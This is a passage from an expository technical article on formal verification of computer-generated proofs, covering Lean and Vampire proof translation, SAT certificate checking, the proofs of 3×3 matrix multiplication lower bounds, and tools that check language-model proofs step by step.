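Translation also protects against mistakes in how a user states a problem to the prover. In Prover9, an older prover, a missing quantifier can change "if all right multiplications are injective" into a condition on particular elements. Bolan and colleagues report making such mistakes, which produced false proofs of the implication that is still open for finite magmas. A translated proof must prove the theorem as stated in Lean, so the kernel would not have accepted these as proofs of the intended implication.

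### Refuting an implication

The converse of the example worked by hand is false, since an associative operation need not satisfy x ◇ y = x. To prove this, take a magma with two elements, 0 and 1, and let x ◇ y be the larger of x and y:

| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

Lean can confirm that this operation is associative by trying all eight choices of x, y and z. The operation does not satisfy x ◇ y = x, because 0 ◇ 1 = 1. The table is a certificate, a record that a short calculation can check even though finding it may take a long search.

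The participants tried all of the roughly 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. A set of 524 of these tables was enough to refute 13,632,566 implications. The approximately 3 × 10^17 tables with five elements were too many to try, so the participants searched promising families of larger magmas instead. One of the best families was x ◇ y = ax + by modulo a prime number.

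A single table can refute many implications, because no law it satisfies implies any law it violates. If it satisfies 50 laws and violates 40, Lean needs to check only 90 facts to refute 2,000 implications. The participants wrote a command called `Facts` that states both lists in one theorem.

Some false implications have no finite counterexample, such as the implication from x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z) to x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x. Under the first law, multiplying x by z on the right and then by y on the left, then repeating both steps, gives x. In a finite magma, each multiplication must therefore be reversible, so starting with the multiplication on the left also gives x. Setting y and z equal to x then gives the second law.

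An infinite magma does not have to behave this way. Bolan and colleagues use the integers with x ◇ y = 2x − ⌊y/2⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The second law fails for x = 1, since 1 ◇ 1 = 2, 2 ◇ 1 = 4, 1 ◇ 4 = 0 and 0 ◇ 1 = 0. The first law always holds because (y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z is either 4y − 2x or 4y − 2x + 1. Half of this, rounded down, is 2y − x, and subtracting that from 2y leaves x. Lean cannot check infinitely many cases one by one, so a formal refutation has to include this argument.

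For some other implications, the participants built infinite magmas one product at a time, usually by making each new product a new element. They then had to prove that the construction could continue forever without violating the equational law.

### Replay and fresh search in Sledgehammer

Isabelle has long had a tool, Sledgehammer, that sends a user's goal to automated provers. It first selects library facts that might be relevant and translates them and the goal into the provers' language. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer has to turn the result into an Isabelle proof.

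According to *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), Sledgehammer usually discards the structure of the prover's proof and keeps only the list of facts used. It gives this list to `metis`, a proof method built on a smaller prover inside Isabelle, which searches for its own proof and replays it through the kernel. In one example, the list had two facts and `metis` needed 23 milliseconds. Sledgehammer then suggests the `metis` call to the user, and Isabelle repeats the search whenever it checks the file.

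A fresh search does not depend on the format of the trace or the prover's rules, and knowing which few facts matter makes the search much smaller. However, `metis` may fail to find a proof that a stronger prover found. According to *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019), Sledgehammer therefore tries several tactics with a one-second limit, including one that replays a detailed proof from the solver Z3, and keeps the fastest that works. If they all fail, it tries to write out a longer proof in Isabelle's ordinary language.

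The Equational Theories Project's translator writes each line of the theorem prover Vampire's derivation into the Lean file, and Lean searches only for the details of each step. An error in any line that the argument needs would therefore make the proof fail. Searching for a new proof from scratch would leave Vampire's derivation unchecked.

### Success rates and causes of failure

The project's translator only had to handle equations between products. In *Lean on Vampire Proofs*, Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026) built one for general first-order logic. Vampire discards substitutions during its search to save time, so their translator makes it repeat each inference in the finished proof to recover them. Each inference becomes a separate Lean theorem whose proof starts by applying the recovered substitutions. The remaining goal usually has no variables left to fill in, and Lean's `grind`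 tactic can prove it.

Bodingbauer and colleagues tested translating Vampire's proofs into Lean on 17,603 standard problems. Vampire proved 7,757 of them, and Lean accepted 7,081 of the translated proofs. In most of the 676 failures, Lean reached its five-minute time limit.

| Form of the problem | Proofs found by Vampire | Accepted by Lean | Time ran out | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in clauses | 3,860 | 3,785 (98%) | 53 | 22 |
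| Ordinary formulas | 3,897 | 3,296 (85%) | 482 | 119 |

The difference between the rows comes largely from preprocessing. Vampire reasons about clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or", so it must first convert ordinary formulas into clauses. The conversion replaces "there is a y" with a name for such a y, and this y may depend on other variables. Bodingbauer and colleagues found Vampire's usual way of choosing those variables so hard to reproduce that they added an option to change it. Their translator also makes Lean read the same formula, sometimes a large one, several times during the conversion.

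Later steps in Vampire's proofs also omit details that Lean needs. Vampire treats a clause as an unordered set and may rearrange it without recording the change, but "p or q" and "q or p" are different propositions in Lean. Vampire also has around 200 inference rules, and the translator has special code for only a small fraction of them. For the others it calls Duper, a prover written in Lean, which has to find its own proof of the step. Lean generally took longer on longer proofs, but Vampire's search time was a poor predictor of Lean's time.

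*Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) addresses several of these problems by making Vampire print more detailed traces, which include the substitutions, the position of any alternative that a step removes, and every rearrangement of a clause. Lean can then prove many steps by applying a ready-made theorem, and it calls `grind` only when no such method applies. The resulting hammer for Lean proved 96,289 of 196,083 Mathlib theorems (49%), given ten seconds for each.

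That figure counts every theorem attempted, including those Vampire found no proof for, so it is not comparable with the percentages in the table. The test was also easier than ordinary use because the hammer received the names of the theorems used in each original proof. Someone proving a new result would have to find the relevant theorems first.

The older figures for Sledgehammer likewise measure search and reconstruction together. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) reports a test by Böhme and Nipkow in which Sledgehammer fully proved 48% of 1,240 goals, with three provers running for two minutes each. *QED at Large* (2020) gives rates of about 40% for HOL Light, 44.5% for Rocq and up to 70% for Isabelle, but cautions that such tests reprove theorems from finished libraries. Success rates may differ in an evolving project, where people often reformulate their goals as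 they explore.

### File sizes and checking times

The number of theorems was a bigger problem for the project than the length of any one proof. Two days after Tao's announcement, Vlad Tsyrklevich complained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that Lean took a minute just to load a file defining the roughly 4,700 laws. Compiling a separate theorem for each of the 22 million pairs was not feasible.

Most of those theorems were unnecessary, because implications can be chained. For example, 1,496 of the laws are equivalent to x = y, which holds only when a magma has no two different elements. If each of these laws implies the next and the last implies the first, then each implies all the others. Proving this cycle in Lean takes 1,496 proofs, which settle 2,236,520 ordered pairs. Reversing every product in two laws also preserves an implication between them, which saves more work. The participants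 formalized 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones, grouping most of the false ones into `Facts` theorems.

The participants used the same idea while searching. After each batch of proofs from Vampire, a program worked out everything those proofs implied, so that the participants could focus Vampire on the pairs still unknown. The Equational Theories Project's *Using the Vampire theorem prover* reports that 1,775 implications came from Vampire, after the participants removed those that followed from others.

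The generated files were still large. Shreyas Srinivas mentions single contributions of 70,000 to 80,000 lines in *CI Lean Environment Check* (Srinivas, 2024), a thread he started. Tao adds there that a major AI company had settled slightly more implications than the project, which had settled 99.9% by then, but that the company's proofs were too long to upload directly. The participants split generated proofs into separate files so that Lean could process them in parallel. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the compiled project at 188.7 megabytes in June 2025 and 135.6 in April 2026.

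Srinivas wanted to replay the finished proofs because he expected contributions from AI systems, which might get a false statement past Lean's usual checks. Tao agreed as long as the automatic checks still took minutes, not hours. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the independent checker `lean4lean`, estimated that replaying proofs with `lean4checker` adds 5–10% to Mathlib's build time. However, `lean4checker` uses Lean's own kernel, so a kernel bug would affect both the original check and the replay.

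`lean4lean` needed more resources. Its first run on the project used all 32 gigabytes of memory on Srinivas's computer and crashed the computer. A second run, limited to two threads, used up to 10 gigabytes, and he stopped it after 45 minutes when he learned that the time was going into checking Mathlib. When restricted to the project, the checker finished almost instantly, and he wondered whether it was checking the right files. The thread ends without an answer, but Bolan and colleagues list both tools among the project's automatic checks.

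Shorter proofs would also reduce the work. Tao challenged others to find an alternative to one 62-step proof from Vampire. In *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted*, Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026) used Vampire and another prover, Twee, to reduce the proof to 20 steps, each a single rewrite.

The kernel has checked about 600,000 implications and refutations, and programs outside Lean derive the other 21 million or so from them. Anyone who relies on the full table of answers must therefore trust those programs too. Bolan and colleagues say that a single Lean theorem could in principle cover the whole table. A later study of associative magmas, *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026), reused the Vampire translator and combined its implications in one Lean theorem, though with some speed problems.

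## Proofs by exhaustive search, from the Pythagorean triples problem to 3×3 matrix multiplication

In the Equational Theories Project, one small table could refute an implication, and Lean could check the table quickly. Proving that no suitable table exists is harder. If a computer does this by trying every possibility, the proof consists of all the failed attempts and can fill hundreds of terabytes.

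The best-known example concerns whether the positive integers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that no such division exists. It is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

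They used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true or false values of variables that satisfy every clause in a list. Each number n has a variable xₙ that is true if n goes in the first part and false if it goes in the second. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the clause x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ (∨ means "or") keeps the three numbers from all going in the second part, and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅ (¬ means "not") keeps them from all going in the first. The solver found a division for 7,824 that takes a second to check. It reported that no division exists for 7,825, which nobody can confirm at a glance.

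In every valid division of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 cannot go in either part. Only the computation shows that every valid division separates these four numbers in this way.

Heule and colleagues divided the problem into a million cases, each fixing the values of 12 to 49 variables, and had the solver divide each case again. The work took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 cores. The proof the solver recorded took up almost 200 terabytes. Compression reduced this to 14 terabytes, still too much to distribute, so the team published only the 68-gigabyte list of cases. Anyone with the list can rerun the solver to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and then check it in another 16,000.

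This arrangement depends on someone keeping the list available. Szeider (2026) points out in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the project's link to the 68-gigabyte archive was dead in August 2026. Later proofs have been even larger. The fifth Schur number, 160, is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into five parts with no solution of a + b = c within any part. Yu and Jia estimate that the proof of this value takes up 2 petabytes, ten times the size of the Pythagorean triples proof.

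### What a DRAT certificate contains

The 200-terabyte proof is in a format called DRAT. A DRAT certificate lists clauses to add to the original formula or delete from it. It ends by adding the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never be true.

To check most additions, a program assumes that every alternative in the new clause is false. It then looks for an earlier clause in which all alternatives but one are false, concludes that the remaining one must be true, and repeats this step, which is called unit propagation. If every alternative in some clause turns out false, the assumption contradicts the earlier clauses, so the new clause follows from them.

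Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a very small example with four clauses:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Each clause rules out one of the four ways to choose values for x and y, so together they have no solution. A certificate needs two additions to show this:

| New clause | Assumption | Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 5. x | x is false | Clause 1 makes y true, and clause 2 then fails |
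| 6. the empty clause | none | Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 then fails |

The DRAT certificate consists of the two lines `1 0` and `0`, where 1 stands for x and 0 marks the end of a list. It does not specify which clauses to use, so the checker has to find them. This search is fast with four clauses but slow with millions. Deletions help by removing clauses that the rest of the proof does not use.

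A newer format, LRAT, gives every clause a number and names the clauses to use:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only x, with the hints 1 and 2. The second adds clause 6, which is empty, with the hints 5, 3 and 4. The checker reads the clauses listed in the hints in order, so it doesn't have to search.

Both formats also allow adding some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones. In the Pythagorean triples problem, the two parts are interchangeable, so the team could require 2,520 to be in the first part. The formula does not imply this, but adding the requirement cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable.

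The rule for such additions allows a new clause C if, for some alternative p in C and every existing clause D that contains ¬p, the clause made from C and the rest of D passes the propagation test. Suppose some values satisfy all the old clauses but make C false. Changing p to true satisfies C and could only make a clause D false if D contains ¬p. But the combined clause is true and everything in C was false, so D must have another true alternative. The formula therefore still has a solution. Breaking a symmetry takes a more elaborate series of these steps.

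### Checking with a verified program

DRAT-trim, the usual DRAT checker, is fast but unverified, and Philipp found faults in it and two other proof checkers that could make them accept a wrong result. According to *Happy Ending* (2024), people usually use a fast, unverified program to convert the DRAT proof to an LRAT proof, which a formally verified checker then validates. If the first program makes a mistake, it produces bad hints, which the verified checker rejects.

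A checker is formally verified if someone has proved, in a proof assistant, that it accepts a certificate only when the formula has no solution. Hints make the checker fast and its correctness easier to prove, because it needs no complicated search code. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, describes a verified checker that processed a proof with 68,667 added clauses in under nine seconds, almost as fast as DRAT-trim could check the proof and add the hints. Philipp had AI agents write a verified LRAT checker, without human review of its code or proofs, and found that on one thread it was as fast as the fastest unverified checker.

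*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a verified check of the entire Pythagorean triples proof, using GRIT, an earlier format with hints. The hints more than doubled the size of the proof:

| Task | Processor-hours | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Original solution | 35,000 | almost 200 terabytes |
| Original check, with an unverified program | 16,000 | almost 200 terabytes |
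| Regenerating the proof for the verified check | 12,200 | 175 terabytes |
| Adding hints | 20,900 | 389 terabytes |
| Verified check | 62,600 | 389 terabytes |

Adding hints and running the verified check took about five times as long as the original check, although the processors may have differed. The checker itself needed only 67 megabytes of memory.

Newer solvers can write hints themselves, so a checker can verify a proof while the solver is running, without storing it. *Happy Ending* describes this method in a proof that every set of 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, contains the corners of an empty hexagon.

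A verified checker does not establish that the clauses express the original question. In the Pythagorean triples proof, a 19-line C program generated the clauses, and a reader has to check that program or trust it.

### Three ways to establish a computation in Lean

An outside checker's answer is not a Lean theorem, so later Lean proofs cannot cite it. Lean users have three ways to turn a large computation into a theorem.

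One is to expand the computation into ordinary inferences. For the four clauses above, the whole proof is short:

```lean
theorem refuted (x y : Prop) (h1 : x ∨ y) (h2 : x ∨ ¬y)
    (h3 : ¬x ∨ y) (h4 : ¬x ∨ ¬y) : False :=
  have h5 : x := h1.elim id fun hy =>
    h2.elim id fun hny => absurd hy hny
  h3.elim (fun hnx => hnx h5) fun hy =>
    h4.elim (fun hnx => hnx h5) fun hny => hny hy
```

Here `h5` is clause 5, and the last two lines derive the contradiction. Each `.elim` splits an "or" into its two cases. The kernel checks every inference, and the proof object grows with the certificate. Mathlib has a command that translates LRAT certificates this way, but Szeider found that it runs out of memory on large ones.

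The second way is to write the checker in Lean and prove one general theorem about it. Suppose that `check f c` returns true if it accepts the certificate `c` for the formula `f`, and that `check_sound` proves that `f` then has no solution. For a particular formula and certificate, the proof is a single line:

```lean
theorem by_kernel : Unsatisfiable f := check_sound f c rfl
```

The kernel accepts `rfl` as a proof only if `check f c` computes to `true`, so it has to run `check` on the data. This avoids a separate inference for each line of the certificate, but the kernel computes much more slowly than an ordinary program.

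The third way leaves that computation to compiled code:

```lean
theorem by_compiler : Unsatisfiable f :=
  check_sound f c (by native_decide)
```

If the compiled `check` returns true, `native_decide` adds `check f c = true` as an axiom, and the kernel does not repeat the calculation. Szeider used this method to turn 174 terabytes of certificates for the hexagon problem into Lean theorems as the solver produced them, without storing any of the certificates.

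### From 19 multiplications to 23

All three ways appear in recent work on matrix multiplication. The usual method for multiplying two 3×3 matrices takes 27 multiplications of numbers. In 1976, Julian Laderman found a way to do it with 23. Each multiplication is between a sum of entries from the first matrix and a sum of entries from the second, with some signs changed. Every entry of the answer is a combination of these products. The count leaves out additions because multiplications determine the running time when the entries are themselves large matrices.

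Nobody knew whether 22 multiplications would be enough. The question is finite over the two-element field {0, 1}, where 1 + 1 = 0. Each multiplication involves 27 yes-or-no choices, nine per matrix: which entries of the first matrix to add, which entries of the second to add, and which entries of the answer receive the result. With 22 multiplications, this gives 2^594 possibilities, a number with 179 digits.

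Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 multiplications are necessary. In March 2026, Chengu Wang raised the bound to 20 over the two-element field. In September, Wang proved a bound of 21, as did Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) independently in *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*. Rudich and Rousseau (2026) proved a bound of 22 in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers*. Tomar (2026) then proved in *The Rank of 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F₂ Is 23* that the minimum over the two-element field is exactly 23.

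The result also covers methods of this kind with integer coefficients, since replacing each even coefficient with 0 and each odd one with 1 gives a method over the two-element field. With fractions or real numbers as coefficients, the minimum is still known only to lie between 19 and 23.

### How Tomar divided the search

Tomar assumes that a method with 22 multiplications exists and first considers only the sums taken from the first matrix. There are 511 possible sums, one for each non-empty selection of its nine entries.

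Some selections are easy to rule out. If every entry of the first matrix is 0 except the top-left one, a, the top row of the answer is a times the top row of the second matrix. Computing these three values takes three multiplications, so at least three of the 22 sums must include the top-left entry.

Wang's table, which Rudich and Rousseau improved, generalizes this argument. It sorts the 8,283,458 possible restrictions on the first matrix into 496 classes and gives, for each class, a lower bound on the number of multiplications the restricted problem needs. If a restriction makes some of the 22 sums equal to 0, the corresponding multiplications drop out and the others must solve the restricted problem. For example, requiring any one sum to be 0 leaves a problem that needs at least 21 multiplications, so only one multiplication can use that sum, and all 22 sums must be different.

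Tomar improved the bounds for 111 classes and added some algebraic conditions. A program then listed all sets of 22 sums that meet the conditions, keeping one from each group of sets equivalent by symmetry. A group can contain up to 56,448 sets, so this saves a lot of work.

The search has three cases, depending on how many of the sums have rank one. A sum has rank one if it includes exactly the entries where some chosen rows cross some chosen columns. For example, the sum of the four corner entries has rank one.

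| Sums of rank one | Partial sets examined | Complete sets to refute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 629,424 | 3,580 |
| 13 | 19,547,416 | 146,319 |
| 14 or more | 3,377,202,242 | 75,177,701 |

For each of these 75,327,600 complete sets, another search tried to choose the sums from the second matrix and the places where the results go. After each choice, it calculated what the remaining multiplications would have to contribute. It abandoned a branch when this was more than they could contribute, and every branch failed.

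Tomar, the paper's only author, chose the problem and credits generative AI tools with helping to find and prove the results, planning most of the proof, and writing the search programs and Lean formalizations. The search programs produce certificates. Lean checkers, each proved sound, verify these certificates, so the proof does not depend on the search programs being correct. Tomar also proved in Lean that the pieces together cover the whole search, so a missing piece would make the final proof fail.

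### Two formal proofs and their cost

Tomar gives two formal proofs of the result. In the first, compiled code evaluates the largest checks through `native_decide`. In the second, the kernel evaluates every check.

| | With compiled checks | Kernel only |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | three standard, plus 4,381,047 | three standard |
| Processor time | about 478,000 vCPU-hours | about 530,000 vCPU-hours |
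| Number of pieces | 4,381,024 batches of certificates | 14.2 million Lean modules |

A vCPU-hour is one hour on one virtual processor of a rented computer. The figure of 478,000 vCPU-hours, about 55 years on one such processor, is for the version with compiled checks.

Tomar reports that compiled code evaluates the checks 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel. A compiled checker handles a partial set in one or two milliseconds, so at these ratios the kernel would need 0.1 to 2 seconds. Even so, the total times of the two proofs differ by only 11%.

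One reason is that the kernel-only proof requires less searching. In the first proof, one supporting result for the case with 14 or more sums of rank one needed a search of about 738 billion steps, too large for the kernel. Tomar replaced that search with a short argument and two searches totaling 74 billion steps. The checkers' speed also seems to matter less than the ratio suggests. At the speeds reported, compiled code could process the partial sets and the steps of the supporting searches in under 10,000 hours, so most of the first proof's 478,000 hours probably went to other parts of the computation.

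### What `native_decide` adds to the trusted base

According to Tomar, anyone who accepts a result from `native_decide` must trust the Lean compiler and runtime, the C compiler that builds the final program, and the arithmetic library it uses, as well as the kernel. Mathlib therefore does not accept proofs that use `native_decide`.

Proofs that use `native_decide` rely on the compiled program agreeing with the Lean definition, and sometimes the two disagree. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported that a function's Lean definition and its compiled code could give different answers, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. The false proof's axiom list included the extra axiom from `native_decide`, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Tomar's first proof used an affected version of Lean, 4.30.0, but the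 faulty function is a low-level tool for cutting up text, and the kernel-only proof does not use `native_decide`.

Even with a correct compiler, Lean can run outdated code, because it finds compiled code by name and does not check that it came from the current definition. Tomar tested this with a toy checker whose compiled code came from an earlier version of its definition, and Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction. For the real proof, Tomar stored each compiled library under a hash of its contents and had every batch record the hash of the library it used. A script accepted only batches with the right hashes.

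Tomar also repeated some checks with Lean's interpreter, which does not use the compiled library but is 45 to 200 times slower. Tomar rechecked 382 batches, mostly the smaller ones, of the 744 selected for this test, and every result matched. The interpreter still runs code produced by Lean's compiler, so a compiler error could affect both results.

The axiom list shows that a theorem depends on compiled code but not whether that code's answers were right. To inspect every axiom added in the first proof, a reader would have to go through more than four million. An independent checker would recheck the general arguments but would again accept the compiled answers as axioms. The certificates for those answers came to about 13 terabytes, and Tomar discarded nearly all of them after checking.

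### The kernel-only proofs of 21, 22 and 23

The formal proofs of the two earlier bounds also use only the kernel and the three standard axioms, but they needed far less computation than Tomar's.

| | Yang and colleagues | Rudich and Rousseau | Tomar, kernel only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| Lean modules | 13,438 | 3,521 | 14.2 million |
| Reported build time | not stated | 11.1 hours on one core | about 530,000 vCPU-hours |
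| Replay | complete, with Lean's kernel | with an independent checker | samples, with Lean's checker |

Yang and colleagues could expand their certificates into ordinary inferences because a mathematical argument greatly reduced the searching needed. They show that a method with 20 multiplications would need three sums from the first matrix whose tables of coefficients are invertible, while an algebraic identity allows at most one. The argument depends on eight searches for whole-number solutions to systems of inequalities. A typical step divides a search into the cases x ≤ k and x ≥ k + 1, and a case ends when some of its inequalities add up to a contradiction. The eight searches end in a total of 1,022 such contradictions, whereas Tomar had to refute 75 million sets.

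An AI system called Qiushi Engine developed the argument, and the team also used OpenAI's Codex to help complete the Lean proof. They replayed the main theorem and everything it depends on, a total of 143,943 declarations, with Lean's own kernel.

Rudich and Rousseau's proof has about a million lines. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote the search programs and the proofs, but the two researchers designed the roughly 1,000 lines of definitions and statements that an auditor has to read. They did most of this design work before any of the proofs existed.

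Those 1,000 lines matter because a small change in the statement would make it false. If the method may assume that xy = yx, 21 multiplications are enough for two 3×3 matrices of ordinary numbers. Such a method fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so it cannot multiply large matrices by dividing them into blocks. Rudich and Rousseau's definition therefore requires the right answer for blocks of every size. They also proved that every valid method of Laderman's kind satisfies the definition, so it does not exclude too much.

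Tomar imported Rudich and Rousseau's table of bounds and their argument about blocks, so the proof of 23 did not have to start from scratch. Raising the bound by one still took tens of thousands of times as much processor time as building their proof. Their results could rule out many sets of 22 sums, but no known argument shortens the remaining search.

Tomar's kernel-only proof is also much harder to check a second time. The kernel checked every module when Lean built it, but Tomar later deleted the parts that contain the certificates. To replay the whole proof, someone would first have to regenerate those parts with the published programs, as with the Pythagorean triples proof.

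Tomar tested this on 24 packages of modules, chosen at random in advance from the 18,191 that make up the main search. All 24 produced the same statements as before. In a separate sample of 9,165 stored parts from the supporting searches, 5,912 passed a replay, and the other 3,253 could not be replayed because they depended on deleted files. Samples like these would probably reveal a widespread fault in the build but miss a single bad module, which matters because a proof by exhaustion needs every case to hold.

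## Checking a language model's written argument one step at a time

Vampire's derivations and SAT certificates are formal, so a program can parse each line unambiguously. A language model usually writes its proofs in mathematical prose. A separate formal proof can establish the same theorem without checking that prose, so several groups have built systems that check the written argument itself.

A language model first splits the argument into steps. For each step, a model writes a theorem statement in Lean or Isabelle, with the facts available at that point as hypotheses and the step's claim as the conclusion. A prover then searches for a proof, using the library and the earlier steps. Some systems also try to prove the claim is false. The system accepts the step if the kernel accepts a proof, refutes it if the kernel accepts a proof of the negation, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

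An undecided step may still be correct, because the prover may be too weak to find a proof that exists. The translation may also be wrong. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs one step at a time and stops at the first error, which can come from the student or from the translation.

Systems differ in how they connect the steps. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) builds a single Isabelle proof one sentence at a time. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) puts `sorry` in every step but one, so Isabelle can test later steps even if an earlier one fails. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) writes a new Lean theorem for each step and adds earlier claims as hypotheses. The kernel checks each of these theorems separately but does not check that a hypothesis in one matches the conclusion of another, so a list of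 accepted steps is not yet a formal proof of the whole theorem.

### Euclid's proof and its temporary assumption

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short, but most of its steps make sense only in context:

| Step | Text | Context needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose p₁, …, pₙ are all the primes. | None. This is a temporary assumption, H. |
| 2 | Let N = p₁ ⋯ pₙ + 1. | The list from step 1 |
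| 3 | Some prime q divides N. | H and the definition of N |
| 4 | No pᵢ divides N, or it would divide 1. | H and the definition of N |
| 5 | So q is a prime missing from the list, which is a contradiction. | H and steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Hence there are infinitely many primes. | The contradiction in step 5, with H removed |

In Lean, the claim in step 4 could have this form, where `S` is the finite set of primes:

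```lean
theorem step4 (S : Finset ℕ)
    (H : ∀ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ↔ p ∈ S)
    (N : ℕ) (hN : N = (∏ p ∈ S, p) + 1)
    (p : ℕ) (hp : p ∈ S) : ¬ p ∣ N
```

If the translator leaves out H, the claim becomes false, because S could be {1}, which makes N equal to 2, and 1 divides 2. A system that also tries to prove the negation would then refute a correct step.

Keeping H for too long causes the opposite error. Under H, one can prove that N is prime, since N is greater than 1 and no prime on the list divides it. Without H, N can be composite. For example, 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. A checker that stored "N is prime" without recording that it depends on H would store a false statement in this case.

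Proofs by contradiction are also hard to check one step at a time. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, starts by assuming that there are finitely many. Mathlib already contains the theorem that there are infinitely many, so a strong prover can derive a contradiction from the assumption and then prove any claim, such as that the product of all the primes, plus one, is even. The kernel would accept both this nonsensical step and its negation.

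*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of the problem. If a proof derives b from a and then c from b, a formal proof that a implies c does not show that either step is right, because a powerful prover can get from a to c another way and bypass the error that an auditor wants to find.

Translators also have to recover context that mathematicians rarely repeat. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes that even in a statement as simple as a = b, the types of the terms come from the surrounding text. The equation (x − y) + y = x, for example, is always true for real numbers but fails for Lean's natural numbers when y is larger than x, because Lean then sets x − y to 0.

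*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for undergraduates in which a model labels each part of a proof as a declaration or an assertion. It accepts all declarations, since students may assume what they like, and uses Lean to check only the assertions. Steps 1 and 2 of Euclid's proof are declarations, so they would need no proof. The labels have to be right, however, because an assertion labeled as a declaration would be accepted without being checked.

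### StepProof, Safe and Hermes

Hu and colleagues tested StepProof on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with correct solutions averaging four to five steps. Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, translated the sentences. Isabelle accepted every step in 6.1% of the solutions on the first attempt, compared with 5.3% when the model translated each solution as a whole. With up to ten retries for each failed step, the figure rose to 27.9%. Because the solutions were correct, the remaining failures came from translation or proof search.

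StepProof treats every sentence as a claim to prove, but many sentences are not. One solution in the MATH collection of competition problems includes the sentence "Make sure you see why this is the case." The same solution uses an inverse modulo 50 before the explanation of why the inverse exists. Hu and colleagues edited 100 number theory solutions to remove such sentences and put the others in logical order, and the share that passed completely rose from 6% to 12%. They add that StepProof works best on proofs that proceed directly from one step to the next.

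*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used Lean to choose among five solutions to the same problem. It gives each step one of four labels: nothing to verify, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. It has no label for a refuted step. A small neural network takes only the sequence of labels as input and estimates whether the final answer is right.

The team obtained 30,809 formal statements from solutions to 500 MATH problems, and a prover allowed up to 16 attempts per statement proved 81.2% of them. Some of the unproved statements may come from wrong steps, so 81.2% is not the rate at which correct steps pass. On a test set of 500 problems, Llama 3.1 answered 49.1% correctly with a single solution. Choosing among five solutions by the Lean labels alone gave 55.1%. The best model trained to score solutions directly reached 58.1%, and Safe, which combines such a model with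 the labels, reached 60.0%. No method of choosing could have exceeded 70.8%, the share of problems for which at least one of the five answers was right. Liu and colleagues estimate that their check needs four to eight times as many model queries as scoring the steps directly.

Hermes checks steps while a model is still working on a problem. It translates a step into Lean and back into ordinary language, and a model judges whether the two versions agree. A prover then tries to prove the claim and its negation. Hermes stores accepted steps and supplies the three most relevant ones as hypotheses for the next check. The search for relevant steps can miss something the next check needs, such as the assumption H in Euclid's proof.

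With Hermes, DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest, rose from 50% to 70%, a gain of six problems. Its MATH score rose from 95.8% to 98.4%. The older DeepSeek-V3.1 solved two fewer AIME problems when Hermes ran without its stored steps.

The prover found proofs for 76% of the translated AIME steps and 87% of those from MATH. Experts who examined samples judged 80% of the AIME translations and 86% of the MATH translations faithful. DeepSeek-V3.2 called Hermes about ten times per AIME problem. At the 80% rate, if translation errors were independent, all ten translations would be faithful in about 11% of solutions. Unfaithful translations matter more in an audit, where every accepted step has to mean what the author wrote, than in a tool that helps a model find an answer.

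Geometry was the most common topic among the steps that Hermes could neither prove nor refute. Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to Mathlib's smaller coverage of geometry, which has about 5,800 declarations compared with more than 56,000 in algebra.

### Checking the translation before using the proof

FaithSieve looks for the first error in a finished proof. A model breaks each step into smaller ones and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each. It keeps assumptions that hold in only one case, such as "m is odd", out of the other case. Because formal checks take a lot of computation, FaithSieve runs them only on the earliest suspicious step and a few steps before it.

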